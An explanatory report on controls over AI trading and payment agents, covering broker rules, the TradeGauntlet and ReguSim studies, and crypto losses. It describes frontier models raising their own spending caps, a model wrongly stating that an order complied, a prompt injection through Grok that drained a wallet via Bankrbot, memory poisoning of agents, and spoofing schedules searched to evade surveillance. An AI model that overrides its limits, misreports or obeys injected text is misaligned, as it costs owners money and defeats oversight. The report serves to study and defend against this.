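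1. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied it to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
2. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
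3. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and, without a working counter, did not stop.
4. Staff looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the old function run on those too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion or so short. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival, Getco, merged with it the next year.

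Knight checked customers' orders when they arrived, but not the much larger number of orders its own software then generated. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. An AI agent can likewise turn one reasonable request into many unreasonable orders, so checking the customer's request cannot replace checking the orders the agent sends.

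### The checks a broker must run

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in 2010, partly to stop brokers from letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private trading venue), and requires controls reasonably designed to:

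- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders outside set price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates
- reject orders that break rules applying before an order is sent, such as a ban on the customer trading a particular share
- restrict access to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

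The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some checks by customers that are themselves registered brokers. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A spending limit that a customer can change, or a promise in the agent's instructions, therefore can't replace these controls. The rule did not prevent Knight's losses, and in 2013 the firm paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under it.

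Brokers like Robinhood send many share orders to wholesalers instead of directly to an exchange. If a wholesaler passes an order to an exchange, the rule requires the wholesaler to check it. The wholesaler may know little about the customer and even less about the agent that placed the order.

The European Union's requirements go further in some respects. They come from MiFID II, its main law on investment firms, and a detailed 2017 regulation. A firm that uses algorithmic trading must test its algorithms away from the live market before using them, and test that its systems can handle twice their recent peak in messages. It must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and run automated surveillance for manipulation. It must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel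 all its unfilled orders.

Under the employee testing terms, disabling Robinhood's agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders it had already sent. The EU rules don't govern the American product, but if Robinhood offered it in Europe, it would be hard to decide whether Robinhood itself was engaged in algorithmic trading. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include an AI agent that decides what to buy and when, but it places the duties on investment firms, not retail customers. A broker that builds the agent into its own app looks more like an algorithmic trader than one that only accepts orders from a customer's software.

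### One order through the checks

Suppose a customer has $5,000 in the agent's account and asks the agent to buy $200 of a share priced at $10. The agent should order 20 shares. The table shows what could go wrong and which check should stop it.

| Fault | What the broker receives | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra zeros | An order for 2,000 shares at $10 | The credit limit, because the order costs $20,000 |
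| One extra zero | An order for 200 shares at $10 | The customer's own limit, if it is below $2,000 |
| A misplaced decimal point | An order for 20 shares at up to $100 | The price limit |
| The agent misses the confirmation and keeps resending | The correct order, 20 times in a few seconds | The duplicate check or a message limit |
| The agent confuses two companies | An order for 20 shares of the wrong company | The customer's approval, if they notice |
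| The agent believes a false report and buys more | A second order for 20 shares, an hour later | The customer's approval, if they doubt the report |

The credit limit would not stop the repeated orders, which cost $4,000 in total. If the duplicate check also failed, real-time monitoring could raise an alert, and a kill function could cancel whatever had not yet traded. Testing might have revealed the resending fault in advance, but it is less likely to reveal every way a language model might misread a request. In the last two rows, the order is valid, and the broker cannot know it is a mistake.

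### A spoof made of valid orders

Manipulation can also consist entirely of valid orders. Suppose a customer's agent has $24,000 in cash and carries out the spoof described at the start, which used false bids for 2,400 shares to sell 300 at a better price. The agent splits the false demand into twelve bids of 200 shares each at $9.98 and cancels them all after the sale.

Each bid was worth $1,996, so a $2,000 limit on each order would not have stopped any of them. Together they were worth $23,952, so the agent could have paid for them all, and their prices were close to the market. A duplicate check might flag twelve identical bids, but the agent could avoid it by varying the sizes slightly. Reports of completed trades would show only an ordinary sale of 300 shares, because the false bids never traded. Surveillance has to include orders and cancellations to find the pattern.

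The tools Robinhood offered in May let an agent place and cancel orders in shares the customer could afford. They are close to those of Byrd's simulated learner, for which spoofing was profitable. A retail agent is slower than that learner, though, and it would be much harder for it to profit in a busy stock. A thinly traded stock is a more plausible target. A customer could also spread the orders across several brokers, none of which would see the whole scheme. American regulators can combine the brokers' records through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, cancellations and trades, but normally only after the trading has taken place.

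### What supervisors expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC, holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from December 2025, warns that agents may exceed the authority their user intended, that their reasoning may be hard to audit, and that a badly designed reward may lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggests that firms consider tracking and restricting agents' actions and deciding where a person should review them.

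These are suggestions, and they mostly concern agents that a firm uses itself. A broker with 150,000 customers' agents on its platform may not know how any of them works, but it can still watch their orders. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found some firms had no procedures to identify patterns of manipulation, and others had not adapted their surveillance to different sources of orders. Agents are a new source of orders, so a broker that monitors them exactly as it monitors people could well be failing to adapt its surveillance too. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) says that FINRA's report for 2027 again covers AI agents.

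In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority also reminded firms that MiFID II applies when they use AI. CFTC staff gave a similar reminder about American derivatives law that December. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that the staff did not explain how rules that depend on intent apply to autonomous systems.

### Who answers for the agent's orders

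A customer who tells an agent to spoof is as liable as one who places the orders by hand. If the customer asked only for profit, a case is much harder to prove because American law requires proof of intent.

Robinhood's employee testing agreement made the user fully responsible for manipulative patterns "regardless of whether you intended it". LexBlog reads the similar customer disclosures as suggesting that the user is responsible even for the AI's criminal violations. A contract can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but it can't make the customer criminally liable for what the AI does, because it doesn't bind a prosecutor or supply a missing intent. It also can't release the broker from its legal duties, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act.

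The broker's duty to have adequate controls is the most settled part of the law, and a regulator can enforce it without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market. In 2014 Wedbush Securities paid about $2.4 million to settle SEC charges that included letting customers control settings on the platforms they used to send orders. But the market access rule only requires controls to be reasonable, so a broker with good surveillance has not necessarily broken it by missing a clever spoof.

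It is much less clear whether a broker that offers an agent is also giving investment advice, which would give the broker further duties to the customer. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be advice, and that it compares acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. But Robinhood's agents can also place the trade, which a friend does not usually do.

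The model's developer has the least certain legal position of the three. A company that sells a general-purpose model has no obvious duty under securities law to watch its users' trades, and it usually knows too little to be liable for helping a manipulator. It might count as an adviser if it designed or marketed an agent to choose investments for customers. LexBlog predicts that the SEC will settle such questions case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation.

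## TradeGauntlet: testing order checks and surveillance

A broker must have reasonable controls on the orders its customers' agents send, but the law doesn't specify which controls work or how much honest trading they block. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulator to measure both. They gave two Claude models ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, with and without checks on their orders. They then tested the same controls against software designed to manipulate prices.

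### The simulated market

TradeGauntlet has one asset and one account under test. Its order book normally holds ten lots (units of quantity) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices, and the simulator refills it every second. The asset's underlying value can move by one tick, the smallest price step, every 30 seconds. The simulator draws these moves and other traders' random orders before the session starts, so Nandi and colleagues can rerun the same session under a different control and compare the results.

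Prices respond to the same imbalance between buy and sell orders that spoofers exploit, but here the imbalance is measured across the whole book, including the tested account's own orders. Suppose the account adds buy orders for 60 lots to a full book. The book then holds 90 lots to buy and 30 to sell, so the imbalance is (90 − 30) / (90 + 30) = 0.5. Under the "step" rule, prices move two ticks towards the heavier side whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.4, so here they rise two ticks. Under the "linear" rule, the probability of a one-tick move equals the size of the imbalance, here 50%. In a third setting, the book has no effect on prices.

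### Two checks and four alerts

The simpler pre-trade check examines each limit order separately. It rejects any order for more than 20 lots, which is twice the normal quantity at the best price. It also rejects an order that would give the account orders at a third price on the same side of the book, or that would trade against the account's own resting order. Six buy orders of ten lots at one price all pass, although together they create the imbalance of 0.5.

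The aggregate check applies the same tests and also caps the account's total resting quantity at 20 lots on each side, so it would reject the last four of those six orders. Both checks can block new orders from an account that cancels nearly all its orders.

After the session, surveillance checks it against four rules. Three detect the pattern of a spoof, in which orders wait on one side of the book, the account trades on the other side, and it soon cancels the waiting orders almost unfilled. One of these rules covers a single very large order, another covers orders at three or more prices, and the third covers several orders that add up to at least three times the normal quantity at the best price. The fourth rule raises an alert whenever the account trades with itself. None of the rules measures intent, so an alert is only a reason to investigate.

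### Detection, prevention and cost

Nandi and colleagues measure three things separately, because a control can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a check that rejected every order would prevent all manipulation, but also all trading. Detection is the share of sessions with an alert. Cost includes lost trades, worse prices and false alarms. To measure prevention, they run a strategy twice, with the same check and the same random events:

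D = final wealth when prices respond to the book − final wealth when they do not

A check that prevents manipulation should reduce the manipulator's D, but a positive D does not prove that a strategy is profitable or manipulative. The manipulative strategies in the study mostly lost money overall because they paid the gap between the buying and selling prices whenever they traded. In one comparison, a legitimate market maker that left its quotes in place for long periods had a higher D than any of the manipulative strategies.

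### Two Claude models at work

Nobody asked the models to manipulate anything in the main study. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. Nandi and colleagues varied four things:

- the task: buy 40 lots cheaply, or act as a market maker with a position of at most 30 lots
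- the prompt: the task alone, or the task with a one-sentence reminder about conduct
- the check: none, the simpler one or the aggregate one
- the price response: none, step or linear

Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model, ran 1,440 sessions covering all of these. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran 240, without the simpler check or the linear response. Neither model set off an alert when buying. In market making, every alert was for a self-match. The table leaves out Haiku's sessions with the simpler check, which also produced no alerts. Two-sided fills are the number of lots bought or sold, whichever is smaller, averaged over sessions.

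| Model and prompt | Alerts, no check | Alerts, aggregate check | Fills, no check | Fills, aggregate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

A self-match happened when a model's new order crossed one of its own older quotes. This looks more like an error than wash trading, but a broker would still have to investigate it.

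The aggregate check reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Based on the averages in the table, the reduction was about 21% with the plain prompt and 8% with the reminder. The cap on total quantity caused only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejections. The limit on price levels caused 63, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices at once, which market makers often do for honest reasons. A broker that loosened this limit could probably recover much of the lost trading, but this would also make it easier to place false orders at several prices.

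The reminder made Sonnet self-match much less often, with no detectable loss of fills. It did Haiku more harm than good, because Haiku rarely self-matched anyway and the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots, or about a fifth. Haiku also gave at least one unreadable reply in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues excluded the sessions with unreadable replies from their comparisons, so the estimated loss of fills may be somewhat off. A firm should therefore test a compliance prompt on the model it will actually use.

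### When zero alerts were guaranteed

Both checks reject any order that would trade against one of the account's own orders, so the self-match alert cannot occur while either is on. Sonnet still sent 16 such orders with the aggregate check in place. The alerts disappeared because the check blocked these orders, so anyone who looked only at the alert count might have thought Sonnet had improved.

The same problem affects the rule on total quantity. The cap is 20 lots, and the rule raises an alert only at 30 or more. An accepted order can only shrink, as others fill it or the account cancels it, so the total can never reach 30. Nandi and colleagues prove that the rule can never raise an alert when the cap is below the alert level. Zero alerts on the buying task are also uninformative, because all four rules require orders on both sides of the market, and an agent that only buys has no sell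 orders.

None of the three spoofing rules raised an alert in the 300 market-making sessions without a check, 240 of which were Haiku's. This is mildly reassuring, but zero alerts in 300 independent sessions would still be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 1% per session, and these sessions were not fully independent because many shared the same random events. The models also had only 12 decisions per session and no training in this market, whereas Byrd's simulated spoofer learned from repeated rewards.

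To avoid being misled, a broker can record the orders an agent attempts and the reason for each rejection. It can also run the agent in a simulator with the checks off.

### A refusal, a search and a learned detector

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the surveillance rules. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers did not reword the request or try another model, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general. An automated search, which needs no language model, found order schedules that gained from moving prices without setting off any of the fixed rules.

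They then tried two other detectors. One divides an account's total number of orders and cancellations by its number of trades, an idea borrowed from European exchange rules. The other is a logistic regression, a statistical model that here combines seven measurements of a session into a probability that it was manipulative. One of these measurements is the share of displayed orders that the account cancelled. They trained the model on 600 manipulative and 50 legitimate sessions.

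| Detector | Manipulative sessions caught | False alarms, large market maker | False alarms, other honest traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders per trade | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The first row understates how well the fixed rules work, because the search selected schedules for evading them. The learned detector had trained on schedules of the same general type, so the last row overstates its performance. It also relied most on one trading habit that appeared in all the manipulative schedules and none of the honest ones, so a manipulator without that habit might be much harder to catch.

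The false alarms would be a serious problem because manipulation is presumably rare. Suppose a broker sees 10,000 sessions a day from customers who trade like the large market maker, and ten of those sessions are manipulative. The learned detector might catch all ten, but it would also flag about 1,500 honest sessions, or 150 for every manipulative one.

Fixed rules can raise many false alarms too. The table shows none, but that depends on which honest traders Nandi and colleagues included. In a separate test, an honest market maker set off the rules in 39 of 40 sessions when it refreshed its quotes every 170 seconds, but never when it refreshed them every 190 seconds.

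### How much does a cap prevent?

How much of the manipulator's gain the cap removes depends heavily on how prices respond to orders, which Nandi and colleagues had to assume. With the cap, an account can add only 20 lots to a full book, which creates an imbalance of 20 / 80 = 0.25. The cap removes the entire gain if prices respond only to imbalances above 0.4, but none of it if they respond to imbalances above 0.2. Both results follow from the choice of threshold, so they are not evidence of how the cap would perform in a real market.

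To make the simulated price response more realistic, Nandi and colleagues used Nasdaq data for Apple, Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft from 21 June 2012. They measured how well the imbalance predicted the price move over the next second and built that relationship into the simulator. The cap reduced the gain from the best strategies they found by about 44% with the Microsoft data and 39% with the Intel data. When only orders near the best price could affect prices, the cap reduced the gain by 24% with the Intel data and not at all with the Microsoft data. These figures are rough because repeated searches produced strategies of quite different quality.

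One day is very little data, and the relationship may not be causal. A book full of buy orders often reflects real demand, which would raise the price even if nobody looked at the book. To test cause and effect, Nandi and colleagues added orders to ABIDES, the simulator that Byrd used, where prices move only because other simulated traders act. The orders moved the price, but six times as many moved it no further within the first second. If real markets work this way, traders gain less from large false orders than TradeGauntlet suggests, and limiting the size of those orders achieves less too.

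The Nasdaq data also have no labels for which orders were manipulative, so they cannot be used to measure how accurate the detectors would be in a real market. Other researchers have used prosecuted cases as labels, but these include only the manipulators who were caught. TradeGauntlet follows a single account, so it cannot test schemes that spread orders across several accounts or brokers.

### Language models as traders and monitors

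*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow trading rules and recognise manipulation by others. The simulated prices follow a fixed path whatever the agent does, and every accepted order fills completely, so the simulator can't show whether manipulation is profitable. It can still show whether a model's order matches its stated reasoning.

The two often differed. In one session, an older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit in the simulated Chinese market. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, but the simulator rejected the order.

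Among current models, the simulator rejected an average of 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's average is misleadingly low because it placed no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and Luo and colleagues counted each of those as a rejection rate of zero. A rough adjustment for inactive sessions raises the averages to about 15% for Astra and 13% for Claude Fable.

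For the surveillance test, Luo and colleagues generated 900 trading records, half of them part of a manipulation such as wash trading, spoofing or a pump and dump. Each monitor had to classify one marked record after seeing up to four records on either side of it. In the table, precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of manipulative records that the monitor caught. F1 combines the two:

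F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores are averages over 45 groups of records, so the last column does not follow exactly from the other two.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
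| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |

The best language models only matched a set of hand-written rules. Kimi caught most of the manipulation, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly six in ten innocent records. The simple statistical model did much better, but it had the advantage of training on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the language models had none. Its perfect F1 on spoofing probably reflects how regular the generated examples were, like the perfect score in TradeGauntlet.

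The language models also relied on account names that hinted at the trader's role, a clue that a real regulator would not have. When Luo and colleagues replaced these with neutral names, every model's F1 score fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

In a final test, the models judged whether 256 past orders complied with the rules. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the account. That number rose to 19 when it also read the trader's explanation, and fell to 2 when it was instructed to check the order for itself. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. A firm that uses a language model to review its agents' orders should probably have the model decide before it reads the agent's explanation. Ordinary software can check rules as definite as a daily price limit without a language model.

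### Supervision in layers

The controls in both studies work on one account at a time. Kurshan and colleagues propose layered monitors that would cover much more. A monitor beside a model could slow or isolate that model within milliseconds, and the firm's monitor would also use information such as position limits. Independent auditors would form a fourth layer, above the model, the firm and the regulator. Regulators could also send firms mandatory software updates for their controls.

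Under the plan, each monitor would record every intervention in a log that nobody can alter. This would help with the problem of guaranteed zeros, because a regulator could count the orders an agent attempted as well as those that got through. However, firms would send regulators anonymised and aggregated data to protect confidentiality, which may make some manipulation harder to detect. If a customer spreads a spoof across three brokers, only someone who can link the three accounts and see the sequence of events can detect it, and aggregation could easily hide both. Kurshan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let several firms compute a result together without revealing their data, but they have not tested whether these would work on order books.

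More layers also produce more alerts, and if each monitor wrongly flags different honest traders, investigators will receive all of the false alarms. In TradeGauntlet, the three detectors combined caught no more manipulative sessions than the learned detector alone, but they raised false alarms on the large market maker from 15 to 23 in 100 sessions.

### Regulators' own tools

Regulators have started to build the top layer themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, its chief executive said in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). He put the FCA's data at a billion rows a day but gave no accuracy figures. At that volume, a tool that wrongly flagged one row in a million would produce a thousand false alarms a day.

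The Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance, proposes an "Agentic Supervisory Model" that could include tools to analyse transactions and order books across markets. A-Team Insight warns that this approach could also generate noise on a much larger scale. A-Team Insight also distinguishes an agent that summarises an alert from one that can close it, which needs stricter controls even if both run on the same model. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the suspected manipulation may not be investigated any further.

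The US CFTC has adopted a Nasdaq surveillance platform that uses full order-book data and raises automated alerts across products and trading venues, according to Markets Media. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the agency was building more AI and automated surveillance tools. A committee member had asked how the agency could remain effective with 20% fewer staff than in late 2024, FedScoop reports. Software can read more orders than people can, but people still have to investigate the alerts. The tools were still being built in October, judging by Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Agencies are also using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026).

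In June, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was finalising a trial system with national regulators to detect market abuse, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026). Poor data may be as big an obstacle for the system as poor AI. Finberg (2026) points out in *The Rise of AI-Enabled SupTech* that the two sides of a trade sometimes report different prices, quantities or times to regulators. Finberg writes for S&P Global, which has a commercial interest because it sells reporting services, but the point is sound. Recognising a spoof depends on knowing whether the cancellation came before or after the trade, and a wrong timestamp can make them appear in the wrong sequence.

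## Losses through AI agents and tools: Bankrbot, Lobstar Wilde and Binance

Unlike a bad trade, which usually leaves the account holder with something to sell, a mistaken crypto payment can leave nothing. AI systems contributed to three such losses in 2026, which differed greatly in size and cause.

| | Lobstar Wilde | Bankrbot | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late February | Early May | 29 October |
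| Loss | Tokens valued at $250,000 to $450,000 | Tokens worth about $150,000 | About $6.3 billion |
| What failed | The agent made its own mistake | An outsider deceived the agent | Thieves captured an internal AI tool on their way to the payment system |
| Returned | Nothing known | About 80% | About $28 million by 2 December |

### A public reply that became a payment order

Bankr lets people trade and send crypto by writing to its bot, Bankrbot, on the social network X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered this wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Grok replies publicly to strangers, so anyone who could get it to post the right instruction to Bankrbot could spend the money.

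The theft went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker gave the wallet an NFT, a one-of-a-kind blockchain token, which widened the wallet's power to make transfers.
2. The attacker sent Grok a disguised message on X.
3. Grok's public reply put the message into plain English and tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent away 3 billion DRB tokens.

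CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* treats the NFT as one part of Bankr's permission system and not the whole explanation. CryptoSlate could not check the attacker's original message, which had disappeared from X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% came back and the rest is in dispute, which would be about $30,000 at the lower valuation.

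The fault was in how the chatbot and the wallet bot were connected. Decoding a message is harmless for a chatbot, and a wallet bot is supposed to obey the wallet's owner. But Bankrbot relied on which account had posted the instruction, when the instruction came from someone else and nobody at xAI had asked for it. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it holds authority that an outsider lacks and uses it on the outsider's behalf. Gong argues that when one system delegates to another, checking that an account was authorised is no longer enough, and every step that matters financially has to stay within what the owner asked for.

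### An agent that lost track of its balance

The Lobstar Wilde loss happened without an attacker. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reports that strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When an X user asked for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all its LOBSTAR tokens.

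The agent's session had crashed shortly before. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026), the crash erased what the agent knew about its balance but left its wallet files intact. The agent could still make payments, but it mistook its whole holding for tokens it had just bought. The software vendor Edge & Node's blog post *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* says that the published post-mortem ruled out prompt injection and that the reset led to a decimal error. Nothing between the agent and the blockchain checked the amount.

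The loss is hard to measure. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* reports that the tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them, but that the recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were too few buyers. The same tokens would later have been worth over $420,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Pash had paid nothing for them. The size of the intended gift is also unclear. The agent wrote afterwards that it had meant to send $4, but other accounts say $100.

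An attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory. In 2025 Patlan and colleagues, led from Princeton University, studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that use crypto. They planted false records in the stored history that an agent consults before it acts. When someone else later made an honest request, the agent mistook the false record for a real event and sent money to the wrong address. The planted memory could outlast the original conversation and affect the agent on another platform. Warnings in the agent's instructions gave weak protection. Training the model to resist such attacks worked better, though the evidence for this was weaker on tasks with several steps.

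Lobstar Wilde, which had lost a true memory, and the ElizaOS agents, which had acquired false ones, all relied on their own notes for something they could have looked up elsewhere. The blockchain records every balance, so software can read the current figure before each transfer. The right recipient is harder to look up because the blockchain does not record whom the user meant to pay, so that information has to come from a list or a confirmation that the agent cannot rewrite.

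### From a job interview to $6.3 billion

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, lost far more in a theft where AI had a much smaller role. The attackers began work in June 2026. They used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool to get into two engineers' computers, according to Binance's own investigation. On 20 October they used one of the company's internal AI tools to help reach more engineers' computers. Nine days later they used an engineer's laptop to get into a service that could submit withdrawals, and drained about $6.3 billion.

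Binance reported in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Presumably the signing system accepted the false withdrawals because they came from a trusted service. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to use company money and its emergency fund to cover all losses. It also rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

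The reported sums need some care, because freezing money, seizing it and returning it are different things, and the figures overlap.

| Date | What had happened to the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Frozen, by Binance's estimate | About $3 billion |
| 12 November | Frozen by the US government and companies | Over $2.7 billion |
| 12 November | Seized by the FBI | Over $1.2 billion |
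| 23 November | Subject to US forfeiture action | Over $1.1 billion |
| 2 December | Returned to Binance | $27.8 million |

The November figures come from The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) and the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). About 0.4% of the loss was returned. *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) describes the recovery as complete, but "recovery" seems to refer to the restored service, since customers could withdraw again by 27 November.

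### How much did the AI tool matter?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new thing about the attack. The other steps were familiar: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. Segal says none of them required a model. People have asked for years what hackers could do with AI, and he says this is the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what they can do with the AI their victims already use.

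This seems right, so the $6.3 billion should not be counted as money lost by AI agents. Neither Binance's statement nor Segal's account suggests that the tool could move money, so it was probably not a financial agent. It is also unclear how much the tool helped the attackers, who had already got into two computers without it and might well have reached the others the same way. But an assistant that can read a company's systems and act on its staff's machines is useful to anyone who takes it over. A company can reduce this risk by giving the tool no more access than the employee using it has, and by requiring fresh approval before it accesses another person's computer.

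Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack". It would have stopped the attack through the job interview, but an engineer has no reason to treat what looks like an ordinary developer tool as unfamiliar. His other suggestion, which is cheaper and possibly better, is that employers promise in advance not to punish employees who report that a job interview may have infected their laptop, since reporting it means admitting to job hunting. Segal has no information that this reluctance caused any delay at Binance.

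### Controls between the model and the money

A spending policy works best outside the model, in software that checks each transfer before anything signs it. Owners can combine its caps and recipient lists with four other controls:

- A delay holds a payment for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it.
- A multi-signature wallet requires, say, two of three keys to approve a payment.
- A short-lived key lets the agent make limited payments until it expires, perhaps after an hour.
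- Separate key custody keeps the signing key where the model cannot read or copy it.

The table gives a judgement of how each would have fared.

| Control | Lobstar Wilde | Bankrbot | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap outside the model | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, unless a stranger can raise the cap | Limits the loss if it covers total withdrawals and intruders cannot change it |
| Recipient list | Blocks the gift, and all other gifts to strangers | Blocks the theft | Works only if each customer has a list |
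| Delay | Helps if Pash is watching | Helps if anyone is watching | Helps with unusually large withdrawals |
| Several signatures | Blocks it if a person checks the amount | Blocks it if a person checks the request | Helps if the signers don't rely on the compromised service |
| Short-lived keys | No help | Might have closed the wallet beforehand | Shortens the life of stolen credentials |
| Separate key custody | No help | No help | No help |

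The last row may be surprising, because people who hold crypto are taught above all to protect their keys, but nobody needed to steal a key in any of these cases. Lobstar Wilde was entitled to use its own key, and at Bankr and Binance the signing system apparently did as it was asked. Separate custody protects the key but doesn't determine which payments should be signed. It is still worth having, because without it one successful attack on the model could reveal the key and permanently expose everything in the wallet.

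A cap on transfers is the most useful control for the two agents. If the wallet software had refused to send more than 1% of its holding of any token in a day, Lobstar Wilde would have given away about $2,500 instead of $250,000, and the Bankrbot thief would have got perhaps $1,500 on the first day. A cap in dollars would be less reliable here, because the software would need a price for a token whose market value was six times what the recipient could get for it. A cap is harder to set for Binance because an exchange routinely sends out huge sums, and a cap low enough to stop a theft quickly would also delay honest customers whenever many of them tried to withdraw at once.

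A spending cap offers little protection if the agent can change it. Nine of ten frontier models raised their own cap in at least one test run, so the cap should be set in a system the agent has no permission to edit. The Bankrbot case suggests that outsiders should also be unable to loosen a wallet's limits, because the attacker's gift widened the wallet's permissions. It would be sensible to let anyone responsible for the wallet lower a limit immediately, but to require the owner's signature and a waiting period to raise one. At Binance, the equivalent danger was the broad deployment permission that Segal mentions. If the same credentials let someone change both the software that submits withdrawals and the software that limits them, anyone who has those credentials can bypass the limits.

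Recipient lists work well for a company that pays the same few suppliers, but poorly for Lobstar Wilde, because part of what it did was give money to people it met on X. The owner of such an agent could put a small sum in a separate wallet for gifts and apply a strict list to the rest of the money.

Extra signatures help only if the signers can disagree. A second language model that reads the same conversation may make the same mistake as the first. Human signers can be misled too. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange, in a theft the FBI also attributed to TraderTraitor. Bybit's signers had approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer. Each signer therefore needs to see the actual recipient and amount on a device that the payment system does not control.

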